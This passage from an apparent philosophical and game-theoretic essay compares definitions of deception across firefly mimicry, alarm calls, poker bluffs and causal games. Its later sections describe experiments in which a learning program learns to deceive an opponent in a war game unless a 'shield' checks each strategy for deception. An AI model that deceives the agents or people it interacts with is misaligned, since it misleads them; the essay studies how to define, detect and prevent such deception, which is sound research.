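Here, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because they pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Functions in living things usually come from natural selection, while the function of a screwdriver or a sentence comes from what someone intended. An ordinary lie therefore also meets the definition, because the liar's intention gives it the function of misleading.

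Alarm calls show how this separates deception from accident. Tufted capuchin monkeys call when they see a predator. Subordinates sometimes also call when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys and gives the caller a chance at their food. If a monkey mistakes something harmless for a predator and calls, the others also flee from nothing. But monkeys call at the sight of predators because such calls have been right often enough, so the mistaken call is an error. The call at the feeding site is deceptive if monkeys make it there because it misleads.

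This only works if we treat calling at food as a separate behaviour. If we group it with all other alarm calls, its function is to warn. Park and colleagues' word "systematic" raised a similar problem about whether to count A's bluffs or all of A's bets. A functional definition does not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide which behaviour has the function.

The account also makes deception depend on a signal's evolutionary history. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an established signal, to its own advantage. They call this a collective error rather than deception, because the misuse has not yet spread because of its effects. They argue that fairly recent selection is enough to give a trick a function. This is their reply to the objection that deception could hardly exist on their view, since victims keep evolving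 defences and no trick lasts long enough to acquire a function. Some male scorpion flies, for example, imitate females to get gifts of food from other males. This trick could never spread to the whole population, but it is clearly an adaptation.

### Signals that are ambiguous, helpful or fair

The weak point in the functional account is the word "misinformation", which Birch argues makes the account far too broad if it has Skyrms's meaning. A bird might have one alarm call for both hawks and snakes. When a hawk appears, the call raises the probability of a hawk, but it also raises the probability of a snake when there is none, even though the bird is being as helpful as its calls allow. Skyrms can try to exclude such a call because listeners gain from it, but Artiga and Paternotte allow deception to benefit listeners. They would have to call it deceptive if selection favoured it for the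 state it produces in listeners.

Birch prefers to define deception as strategic exploitation. The sender's signal prompts a response that the receiver has only because it is beneficial in some other situation, and the signal works by making that other situation more probable. The sender's strategy must also have survived at least partly because of how receivers respond. The Photuris flash meets this definition, since males approach flashes only because doing so benefits them when a mate is there. The bird's alarm call doesn't meet it, because taking cover helps whether the danger is a hawk or a snake.

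This definition does not require that the victim suffer, and Birch describes an animal that seems to deceive for the victim's good. Adult pied babblers, birds of the Kalahari, make a purring call when they bring food, and their nestlings learn to associate the call with food. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults make the same call just after an alarm, with no food to offer, and the fledglings follow them away from the predator. The fledglings follow because the call has previously come with food, not because they have learned anything about predators. Birch found no other persuasive case. This kind of deception requires an unusual situation in which the sender knows better than the receiver what is good for the receiver, as parents often do.

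Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation* (2019), argues against Skyrms's definition with an example in which neither player seems to exploit the other. A sender sees which of three equally likely states holds and signals to a receiver, who picks an action. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
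| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender and receiver disagree only about states 1 and 2, where the sender wants action 3 and the receiver prefers to match the action to the state. Under the sender's favourite arrangement, the sender averages 10 and the receiver 8.67. Under the receiver's favourite, the sender averages 4.67 and the receiver 10. Martínez works out a code exactly halfway between the two, with averages of 7.33 for the sender and 9.33 for the receiver. In this code, the sender asks for action 3 in 70 per cent of state 1 cases and 30 per cent of state 2 cases.

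When the sender asks for action 3 in state 2, the signal lowers the probability of state 2 from 33 to 30 per cent. The sender gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, yet a neutral designer looking after both sides might well have chosen the code.

Martínez is willing to call such signals deceptive, but he denies that they must be manipulative, because we can judge fairness only by looking at the whole code. The example is limited because the halfway code is not a Nash equilibrium, so two self-interested players would not be expected to keep using it. But his point does not depend on perfect fairness. Skyrms's own illustration uses the arrangement that is best for the sender, and even there the receiver averages 8.67, compared with at most 6.67 from ignoring all signals.

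Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the firefly's victim is misled at all. He learns from the flash that he is dealing with either a real female or a mimic, and that is true. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the facts. In the invented figures above, when a Photuris is there, the male's score falls from 1.81 before the flash to 1.13 after it. He is better informed because the flash has correctly ruled out the possibility that nobody was there, even though he is about to be eaten. A's bluff has the opposite effect, raising B's error from 0.50 to 0.89. By this measure, the poker bluff is a clearer case of misinforming someone than the textbook example from nature.

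Fallis and Lewis offer a new account of what signals mean, designed to explain how the male is misled, rather than concluding that mimicry is honest.

### The reply: a false representation

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) respond to Birch and to Fallis and Lewis by dropping the probabilistic reading of misinformative states and defining them instead as states that represent the world falsely. They also treat deception as a kind of mimicry. On their account, a trait is deceptive if it partially copies some model and its function is to put the receiver, through that resemblance, into the same state the model would produce, but with false content.

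On this reading, a male Photinus has an inner state that normally registers a receptive female. The state represents "female here", not "female or predator here", so the male represents something false when a Photuris flash sets it off and no such female is present. An ambiguous alarm call hides part of the truth without making the listener represent anything false, so it isn't deceptive. Neither is the resemblance between viceroy and monarch butterflies. Both taste bad, so a bird that confuses them fails to learn which one it has seen but is right to leave it alone. Martínez is not among the critics they answer, but the same distinction might also rule out deception in his code, since a receiver who took the signal to mean "state 1 or state 2" would be correct.

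This deals with the counterexamples, but the account now depends on what a firefly's inner state represents, and Artiga and Paternotte decline to choose a theory of representation. They use "representation" loosely enough to cover insects and suggest theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of registering. Birch designed his definition to avoid such questions, because he thinks animal signals have false content only in special circumstances. In poker, the question is whether a player like B, who gives a bluff a probability of 1/3, represents anything falsely. The answer may be different for an opponent who has adjusted to bluffs.

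The reply also has a consequence for game theory. A game consists of players, states, signals, actions and payoffs, and usually doesn't specify what the players represent. Artiga and Paternotte argue that a definition of deception based on those elements alone leaves out what matters. In the betting game, for example, we can use algebra to work out how often B should call, but not whether B believes the hand is strong.

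### People who mislead without meaning to

Krstić regards the functional account as the best theory available, partly because it covers deceivers that send no signal, and he extends it to human behaviour. To do this, he separates the result of a behaviour from its function. The Photuris flash brings food, which is its result, by misleading males, which is its function. An animal could be sensitive to the result without knowing the function, and Krstić thinks people are sometimes in the same position. He calls such people deceptive but not deceitful, a term he reserves for those who intend to mislead. The function can come from learning or culture as well as from evolution.

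Krstić gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who used drops of belladonna, a plant extract, to widen their pupils and look beautiful. Modern research links wide pupils to sexual arousal, and one hypothesis is that men find them attractive for that reason. If so, the drops worked by giving a false impression of arousal, which the women had no way of knowing. Krstić concludes that they deceived people without intending to.

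The simplest answer for a defender of the intentional definition is that we already have a word for this, "misleading". On this view, the women misled their admirers but did not deceive them, just as Mary did not deceive John when her phone showed the wrong day. Krstić would reply that Mary misled John by accident, whereas the drops misled people regularly, and that this was partly why women used them. The defender can accept that difference and still deny that the women deceived anyone.

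The defender can also question whether men formed any belief about arousal, true or false. Perhaps they simply liked wide pupils. In that case nobody was misled, and the example fails by the functional account's own standard. Explaining why a preference evolved does not establish what people with that preference believe.

Krstić anticipates the objection that his argument is circular, since he uses such cases to support the functional account and uses the account to classify the cases. He answers that Skyrms's and Birch's definitions classify them the same way. But both definitions are of biological deception and were made for creatures without intentions, so their agreement will not persuade someone who thinks human deception is a different thing.

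Some of this dispute is about words. If "deceitful" means what the defender means by "deceiving", both sides can describe the Venetian women in the same terms. They still disagree about whether deceit and mimicry are two forms of one phenomenon, and the answer matters for blame. Krstić thinks the women were probably blameless, because nobody could have expected them to realise what they were doing.

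### From the flash to the bluff

The firefly example shows that a behaviour can exist because it misleads, even if nothing in the animal represents the victim's mistake. So a poker program's bluffs may have the function of misleading even though the program doesn't represent its opponent's mind.

A bluff's resemblance to a strong bet does not show that its function is to mislead. When A bets 2 chips on a weak hand, the bet is identical to one on a strong hand, a closer match than any firefly achieves. But under the functional account, a copy is deceptive only if misleading explains why it is there. We can trace that connection for Photuris, because the flashes would bring no food if the males could tell the difference. For a program, we would have to know whether its training counts as a kind of selection, and how bluffing raised its score. In the betting game, the explanation is not the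 obvious one, because the profit from bluffing comes from the strong bets that B calls, and in those deals the bet has moved B's belief about the hand towards the truth.

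## Whether an opponent who expects bluffs is deceived

In the betting game, B is a calibrated opponent, who correctly estimates the probability that A is bluffing. One objection to calling A's bluff deceptive is that B seems to have no false belief, and a player who causes no false beliefs deceives nobody.

### B's beliefs are right on average

The arithmetic supports the objection. In equilibrium A bets three quarters of all hands, and after a bet B gives a weak hand a probability of 1/3. A checks the remaining quarter, all of them weak, so after a check B is certain that A is weak. The average of B's probabilities is

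(3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2,

which is what B thought before A did anything. This doesn't depend on how often A bluffs. If A never bluffs, B's probability is 0 in half of the deals and 1 in the other half. If A bluffs with every weak hand, it is 1/2 every time. As long as B knows A's strategy and revises probabilities correctly, A cannot push B's beliefs in one direction overall. A's play even leaves B better informed on the whole, since B's average Brier score, the measure of error used for the fireflies, falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

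Some economists include this objection in their definition of deception. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) cites Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs. They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the players' strategies, and they conclude that false beliefs are incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis.

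The objection holds in some cases. If all referees exaggerate their candidates' abilities by the same amount, and all employers know it, the employers subtract the exaggeration and arrive at the truth. The letters then contain lies but deceive nobody. But B can't make a similar correction, because A makes the same bet with a weak hand as with a strong one. B can work out from A's habits how often the hand will be weak, but not whether it is weak this time.

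### Sobel's comparison with other messages

Sobel answers the objection by comparing the receiver's belief with the beliefs the sender could have produced instead. In his model, the sender knows the true state of the world and chooses a message, which may be an action such as a bet. The receiver sees the message and assigns a probability to each possible state.

Write θ for the true state and μ(· | m) for the receiver's probabilities after message m. The message is deceptive if there is another message n, a number p that is at least 0 but less than 1, and a set of probabilities ρ such that

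μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where μ(· | n) gives the true state some chance and ρ gives it none. So a deceptive message leaves the receiver with a blend of two beliefs. One is a belief that the sender could have produced with a different message, and the other is completely wrong.

When A bets a weak hand, θ is "weak", m is the bet and n is a check. If we write the probabilities in the order (weak, strong), B would have (1, 0) after a check and has (1/3, 2/3) after the bet. Since

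(1/3, 2/3) = 1/3 (1, 0) + 2/3 (0, 1),

the bet is deceptive, with p = 1/3. B's accurate knowledge of A's habits doesn't prevent this, because the figures 1/3 and 2/3 already take that knowledge into account.

Under Sobel's definition, A's bet with a strong hand is not deceptive, because the only alternative, a check, would have convinced B that the hand was weak. The definition therefore distinguishes between two bets that look identical to B.

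Sobel agrees that a sender does not deceive a rational receiver "on average", but in particular cases the sender still leads the receiver to a worse decision. The receiver knows this will happen and can prevent it only by ignoring the messages altogether, which would also lose the information in them.

Under this definition, A's bet with a strong hand becomes deceptive if the rules let A show the card before B decides. Showing the strong hand would give B the belief (0, 1), while an ordinary bet still gives (1/3, 2/3), which equals 2/3 (0, 1) + 1/3 (1, 0). This result is awkward because the bet moves B's belief towards the truth and A is playing exactly as before.

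Sobel accepts results of this kind. He considers revealing part of the truth deceptive when the sender could reveal all of it, and he notes that under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, omitting information may also be deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte disagree because they want to distinguish hiding the truth from deceiving. Their view fits poker better, since players are supposed to conceal their cards. The disagreement doesn't affect A's weak bet, which is deceptive under Sobel's definition whether or not A could have shown the card.

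### Damage, charades and bluffs

Sobel's definition of deception concerns only beliefs. He defines three further terms for what happens to the players' payoffs:

- A message is *damaging* if a different message would have given the receiver a better result in the true state.
- A move is a *charade* if the sender would have done better with a different move had the receiver known the true state.
- A *bluff* is a charade that is also deceptive.

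If B could see A's weak hand, B would call the bet and A would get −2, while checking would give A 0. The bet is therefore a charade, and because it is also deceptive, it is a bluff. A's bet with a strong hand is not even a charade, because an informed B would fold and A would get 2, the same as from checking. A bluff in this sense need not earn more than checking, so A's equilibrium bluff qualifies without the change that Začiragić and colleagues' definition needed.

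Something done only to influence what others believe can also be honest. In a standard economic model, able workers get a degree only to prove their ability, and wouldn't get one if employers could see that ability directly. Employers correctly conclude that these workers are able, and nobody ends up with a false belief.

A's equilibrium bluff is not damaging under Sobel's definition, which compares it with a deal in which A checks a weak hand. B averages 2 chips against the bluff, the same as B wins when A checks. Under Skyrms's definition the same bluff costs B 2 chips, because the comparison is with a deal in which B knows A's hand.

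Sobel proves that deceptive messages are damaging under certain conditions, but his model assumes that the message doesn't directly affect the receiver's payoff. A bet does, because it raises the amount that B can win or lose by calling. His proofs therefore don't apply to the betting game.

He calls poker perhaps the canonical example of a game with bluffing. He writes that even rational opponents associate large bets with good hands and may fold. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false. A bluff need not involve a lie, because a bet is only an indirect statement about the hand.

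Sobel also claims that in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the informed player bluffs only if their equilibrium strategy is mixed. A mixed equilibrium strategy involves bluffing except in unusual cases, such as when the other player's choice makes no difference to the informed player.

Ahmadi and colleagues hold that a fixed and public mixed strategy deceives nobody. Sobel's definition also finds no deception in rock-paper-scissors, where the only thing to hide is the next move and neither player has private information to signal. They disagree about poker, where a player who randomises also affects what the opponent believes about a card that has already been dealt. Sobel has the better case there, since B can know A's whole strategy and still give up the pot because of a wrong guess about the card.

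### Does the sender need a model of the receiver?

Sobel requires more of the sender in his prose than in his formula. He writes that deception, unlike lying, requires a "theory of mind", because the speaker must have a model of how the audience interprets her behaviour. He also describes deception as a deliberate attempt to induce incorrect beliefs. But the formula contains only the true state, the available messages and the receiver's probabilities. If A tosses a coin to choose which weak hands to bet, without considering B, those bets satisfy the formula just as well as bets A makes to frighten B.

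We could reconcile the two by taking μ to be the sender's estimate of what the receiver will believe. Sobel suggests something like this for games in which the players start with different beliefs, and he adds that a sender may then intend to deceive and fail. In equilibrium the estimate equals the receiver's actual beliefs, so the mathematics is the same on either reading.

If μ in Sobel's definition stands for the opponent's actual beliefs, the bluffs of a program like Pluribus can be deceptive no matter how the program chose them, and the definition is in effect behavioural. If μ is the sender's estimate of those beliefs, the bluffs can be deceptive only if something in the program serves as that estimate.

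### Three baselines for "misled"

Whether A misleads B depends on the baseline we compare B's belief to. The baseline could be B's belief before the bet, the most accurate belief A could have given B, or the belief B ought to have after the bet, given A's strategy. The table applies each baseline to a bet with a weak hand.

| Situation | B's belief before the bet | Best available message | What B ought to believe |
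| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bluffs with half of the weak hands, and B knows it | Misled | Misled | Not misled |
| A bets every hand, and B knows it | Not misled | Misled, if B would take a check as a sign of weakness | Not misled |
| A bluffs with half of the weak hands, but B thinks A never bluffs | Misled | Misled | Misled |

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, use the first baseline. They count a signal as misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate than they were before. With only two possible states, any fall in the probability of the true state makes the receiver less accurate on every measure. In one of their examples, which they call clearly misleading, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as it does in A's bluff.

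Fallis and Lewis count a misleading signal as deceptive only if the sender benefits in a way that makes the signal no accident. They think that being part of an equilibrium explains very well why a behaviour persists, and they accept one example in which the misleading signal earns exactly the sender's average. A's bluff, which earns the same as a check, should therefore count as deceptive. They also say that deception should be possible in poker even if the receiver knows that the sender is engaged in it.

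Sobel gives two reasons for rejecting the first baseline, and a stubborn opponent illustrates both. Suppose B believes A has a strong hand with probability 0.9, whatever A does. When A is weak, both a bet and a check leave B further from the truth than the original probability of 1/2. By the first baseline, A deceives B with either move, even though neither influences B. This can't happen if B reasons correctly, because B's probabilities would then have to average 1/2, so the problem arises only outside equilibrium.

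The disagreement in the second row of the table is harder to settle. When A bets every hand, the bets carry no information, so it seems odd to say that they mislead anyone. But A could have revealed the weak hand by checking and chose not to. Whether that deceives B depends, again, on whether we count withholding information as deception.

The third baseline instead tests whether B understands A. That is a reasonable question, but B can understand A and still be misled. If understanding ruled out deception, a con artist who published accurate statistics about their frauds could not deceive a careful reader of those statistics, even one who then bought a fake.

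### Victims who know only the averages

By the third baseline, only a victim who misunderstands the other player's strategy can be deceived. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, show how such a misunderstanding can last. Their players know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not how the behaviour varies within the group, and they rely on the simplest theory that fits what they know. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this reasoning with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

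Sobel works through one of their examples, in which two players, Row and Column, play a zero-sum game twice. Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. The table gives Row's gain, which is Column's loss.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

Column does better by choosing Right when Row chooses Up and Left when Row chooses Down. Half of the people who play as Row are simple and choose Up both times. The other half are shrewd and choose Up, then Down. Column knows that simple players always choose Up and that shrewd players choose it half of the time, but doesn't know that shrewd players always choose Up first.

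After seeing Up in the first round, Column works out the probability that Row is simple as

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The correct figure is 1/2, since both types begin with Up. Column now expects a second Up with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6 and plays Right, which is the better choice whenever the probability of Up exceeds 7/9. A shrewd Row plays Down and wins 7. But only half of Row players choose Up in the second round, so Column loses 5 on average by playing Right and would have lost 2.5 by playing Left.

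Even under the third baseline, Row deceives Column here. The trick resembles the pool shark's. It would not work on conventional, fully rational players, who would know the order of the moves.

People do seem to fall for such tricks. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) ran games in which some senders were malevolent and one period mattered more than the others. In several versions, about a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This strategy earned more than the others observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the key period. The results did not match standard equilibrium predictions but could be explained if three quarters of the subjects reasoned coarsely. That share comes from fitting a model to the subjects' choices, so it is weaker evidence about how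 they reasoned than about what they did.

A similar trap is possible in the betting game. Suppose A and B play equally often for ordinary stakes and for stakes ten times as high. A never bluffs in the small game and bluffs with nine weak hands in ten in the large one. Across both games, 31 per cent of A's bets are bluffs. If B looks only at this combined rate, B folds to every bet, because calling becomes profitable only above one-third. A then averages a total of 20 chips over one deal of each game, compared with 16.5 from equilibrium play. In the large game alone, 47 per cent of A's bets are bluffs, so B should call there.

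An equilibrium strategy doesn't mislead an opponent this way in the betting game, because A bluffs at the same rate for any stakes. In real poker, the right rate depends on the size of the bet and other factors, so an opponent who knows only a program's average rate could misjudge a particular bet. Loeliger had to work out Pluribus's habits from a limited number of hands, so he may have been misled by the standard of the third baseline, even though B was not. Nobody recorded how likely he thought a bluff was, so we can't check.

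### Fireflies whose prey have adjusted

The same dispute arises over fireflies. The blog post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes a hypothetical firefly exploring a patch of forest that may contain a mate, a predator or nothing. At first only mates flash. Then predators start copying the flash, and over many generations the prey adjust to the new odds.

| What is there | Before a flash | After a flash, prey not adjusted | After a flash, prey adjusted |
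| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The first predators to copy the flash clearly misled their prey, who lowered their probability that a predator was present from 1/6 to 0 when one was there. Once the prey have adjusted, a predator's flash raises that probability to 1/3. The question in the post is whether the flash is still deceptive after the prey have learned to expect mimicry.

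Fallis and Lewis admit that the predator's flash seems deceptive, but they conclude that it is only sneaky. They compare it to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over a cup and find it empty, the chance of each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, so the chance of a wrong answer has risen too, but you have learned something true and nobody has misled you. The flash likewise rules out an empty patch without changing the relative odds of a mate and a predator.

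Under the same test, A's bluff is still misleading after B has adjusted, because a bet has no empty patch to rule out. Adjusting to bluffs reduces B's error but does not reverse its direction.

One reply to Fallis and Lewis is that they count the wrong states. A commenter on the post imagines a population in which 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether they are good, and an evil liar says yes. This raises the probability that you are talking to an evil liar from 2 per cent to about 4, so in one sense you are better informed. But even though you knew the proportions in advance, the lie misleads you about what you wanted to know, because it lowers the probability that the stranger is evil from 51 per cent to about 4.

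Another commenter applies this to the fireflies. The prey's probability of a predator moves in the right direction, but its probability of a mate rises from 1/3 to 2/3 when no mate is there, and it comes closer because it hopes for a mate. This seems to explain why the lure works. It also means that whether the flash misleads depends on whether the receiver is concerned with the presence of a mate or of a predator.

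Different measures of accuracy can also give conflicting results. The same commenter describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness points south, the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3 and that of south from 1/4 to 2/3, so the searcher walks away from the object. Accuracy improves if it is measured only by the probability of the truth, but it worsens under the Brier score, where the error rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

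In a later talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel stops looking for a single measure and proposes a family of definitions. Each is paired with a class of preferences, and behaviour is deceptive under a definition exactly when it harms any player whose preferences are in the matching class. Under his earlier definition, whether the firefly predator deceives depends on what else she can do. If her only alternative is silence, and hungry predators always flash, silence would convince the prey that no hungry predator was there, so the flash is not deceptive. If she could also give a flash that identified her own species, copying the flash of the prey's mates is deceptive.

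Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, reply to the puzzle by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. They propose that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. The firefly's flash means "I am a receptive female of your species" because it conveys this between males and females who both want to mate. A predator's flash is therefore false, however well the prey have adjusted. The word "wolf" would still mean wolf even if most of the people shouting it were lying. Fallis and Lewis also reversed their earlier verdict on mimicry in the account of signals they proposed in 2021.

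This reply doesn't extend to bluffing. Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge that their proposal assigns no meaning where there is no suitable situation of common interest, and two-player poker has none, since whatever helps one player hurts the other. B pays attention to A's bets only because they are more common with strong hands, since betting a weak hand risks chips. The players never use bets cooperatively, so a bet can't acquire the meaning "my hand is strong". A's bluff therefore makes B's belief about the hand less accurate without being a false statement.

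## Deception defined by intention, and its version in causal games

Philosophers have mostly defined deception by the deceiver's intention. James Edwin Mahon surveys their definitions in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). In the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. By this definition, a poker program without intentions would not deceive anyone, even when it won by bluffing.

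Some researchers who model games as causal graphs define an agent's beliefs and intentions by what it would do if its circumstances were different. This lets them avoid asking whether programs have human-like intentions.

### What the intention clause excludes

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Mahon considers this too broad, because it covers honest misunderstandings and even a white object that looks red in a certain light. In one of his examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi caused Paul's false belief without intending to.

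Suppose instead that Steffi wrongly believes there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul so. This time she means him to believe it, but she believes it too, as Mary did when her phone showed the wrong day. The intention clause excludes the misunderstanding about Lewis, and the requirement about the deceiver's own belief excludes this sincere mistake. Many philosophers say Steffi misleads Paul in both conversations without deceiving him. Others, including Chisholm and Feehan, think people can deceive without intending to.

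Under the traditional definition, people can deceive without words. Someone trying to catch a thief can deceive the thief by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday, so a bet or a feint could deceive too. The definition requires success, so a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive.

Some philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence. On this view, Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in vampires, but he does if he writes a book of bogus proofs that convinces Ben. A bluff meets this condition because B treats the bet as evidence about the hand. Other philosophers also count it as deception to keep someone from learning the truth, for example by hiding part of a newspaper. Mahon replies that this leaves a person ignorant rather than mistaken.

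The traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. Carson's version requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true, and the causal-game definition follows that wording. For example, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, he deceives her under Carson's version. He doesn't under the traditional definition, because he didn't believe the bridge was dangerous. Mahon doesn't find this objection to the traditional definition compelling.

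### Games drawn as causal graphs

Papers on deceptive programs often don't define deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

A causal game makes a formal definition possible. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, describe it as a graph with three kinds of variable:

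- Chance variables are things that no player chooses, such as a dealt card.
- Decision variables are the players' choices.
- Utility variables are the players' payoffs.

Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision comes from something the player knows when choosing. In one of their examples, a worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The graph has an arrow from the worker's temperament to the decision about university, and another from that decision to the job offer. It has no arrow from temperament to the job offer, because the system can't observe temperament. Similarly, a graph of the betting game would have no arrow from A's card to B's decision, because B can't see the card.

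Each chance or utility variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values once the values of its causes are known. A decision variable gets such a rule only when the player picks a strategy.

Causal graphs let us ask what would happen if someone intervened in the game by setting a variable to a chosen value. Suppose hard-working people are more likely to go to university, so a degree is evidence of hard work. If a new law sent everyone to university, a degree would no longer be evidence of hard work. We can also ask whether the players would adapt to the intervention. A hiring system that took account of the law would stop favouring graduates, while one that didn't would keep favouring them.

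A structural causal game moves all randomness into background variables. A setting gives a value to every one of these variables. A setting and a strategy for each player together determine everything that happens, so we can ask what would have happened in a particular deal if one thing had been different.

### A war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, define deception in causal games and test the definition on a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and either attacks or holds back.

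The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The table gives the signaller's payoffs.

| Signaller | Opponent holds back | Opponent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
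| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues study, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, because a retreat brings an attack. It would get 3 by retreating if the opponent never attacked. Since both types defend, the opponent still puts the chance that the signaller is strong at 0.9 after seeing it defend. The opponent therefore gets 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking.

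The signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest signaller, who defended when strong and retreated when weak, would average 2.8 against the same opponent.

Sahbane and colleagues define three terms:

- **Belief.** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
- **Intention.** An agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its strategy over an alternative. If those outcomes were certain to happen anyway, it would be willing to choose the alternative.
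- **Deception.** A signaller deceives an opponent about a proposition if the signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision, the opponent falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller does not believe it.

Suppose the signaller is weak and defends, and the opponent holds back. The opponent would also have held back if it had observed a strong signaller, and would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

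The test for intention compares always defending with the honest strategy. If the opponent were certain to hold back, the honest strategy would earn 3 every time, while always defending would earn 2.9 on average. The signaller would then switch to honesty, so it defends when weak to prevent an attack. It also doesn't believe that it is strong when it is weak. All three conditions hold, so the equilibrium player deceives its opponent in the one game in ten when it is weak.

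This is deception even though the opponent's probability of 0.9 is correct and the signaller's action doesn't change it. Sobel's definition gives the same result if a retreat would have revealed the weakness.

The first condition for deception concerns the opponent's decision, whereas the traditional definition requires the deceiver to intend the false belief itself. The difference is small if believing something only means acting in a certain way, since a signaller who makes the opponent hold back has also made it believe something. But the signaller can meet the first condition without caring what the opponent thinks.

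The belief test gives an odd result when a player chooses at random. In the betting game, B would fold if it saw that the hand was strong and call if it saw that the hand was weak. Suppose B tosses a coin to decide how to answer a bet. By this test, B believes that the hand is strong whenever the coin toss results in a fold and that it is weak whenever the toss results in a call, even though B's probability of a strong hand is 2/3 in both cases.

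### A deceiver with no belief about its own type

When Sahbane and colleagues check the last condition, they mistakenly write that the signaller does not believe it is weak. The false proposition is that the signaller is strong, so the condition requires that the signaller not believe it is *strong*. The signaller meets this condition, and their conclusion stands.

It is true because a player who always defends would do so after observing either type. By the belief test, such a player has no belief about its own type, even though it has just observed that type. The sentence with the slip is also true, but irrelevant to the condition.

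Whether the signaller deceives therefore depends on whether we use Carson's wording or the traditional one. The traditional wording requires the signaller to believe that it is weak, and by this test it doesn't, so it would not be a deceiver. Under Carson's wording, it deceives in the same way as Michael with the bridge. But Michael didn't know whether the bridge was safe, whereas the signaller has the information and has no use for it in this game.

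The information does affect the intention test. A signaller that can't see its own type would also always defend, but it couldn't follow the honest strategy. Always retreating would average 2.1 even if the opponent were certain to hold back, compared with 2.9 for always defending. This signaller would defend whether or not it faced a threat, so it doesn't defend in order to prevent an attack and therefore doesn't deceive anyone.

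In a second game from the same paper, the signaller has a relevant belief. It sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and reports a number to an opponent, who bets on the true number. The signaller usually gains only if the bet is right, but in one game in ten it gains more if the opponent bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. A deceptive signaller reports that next number in those games. The opponent still does best to trust the reports, since nine in ten are true. Because this signaller's report depends on the true number, it passes the test for believing that number, and it meets both the traditional definition of deception and Carson's.

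These tests are precise enough for a computer to run. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every setting of a game and checks whether the signaller deceives in any of them. They used it as a "shield" during training, so that a learning program could adopt a better strategy only if the strategy passed the check. The learning program learned to deceive in the war game when trained without a shield, but learned the best honest strategy in both games when trained with one.

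They compared this with a method that removes the signaller's influence on the opponent during training. That method also produced honesty in the war game, but in the number game the program learned nothing, because influencing the opponent was its only way to score. Sahbane and colleagues note that both games are easy to solve by hand and that checking every setting might be impossible in larger games.

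### Intention as the reason for a choice

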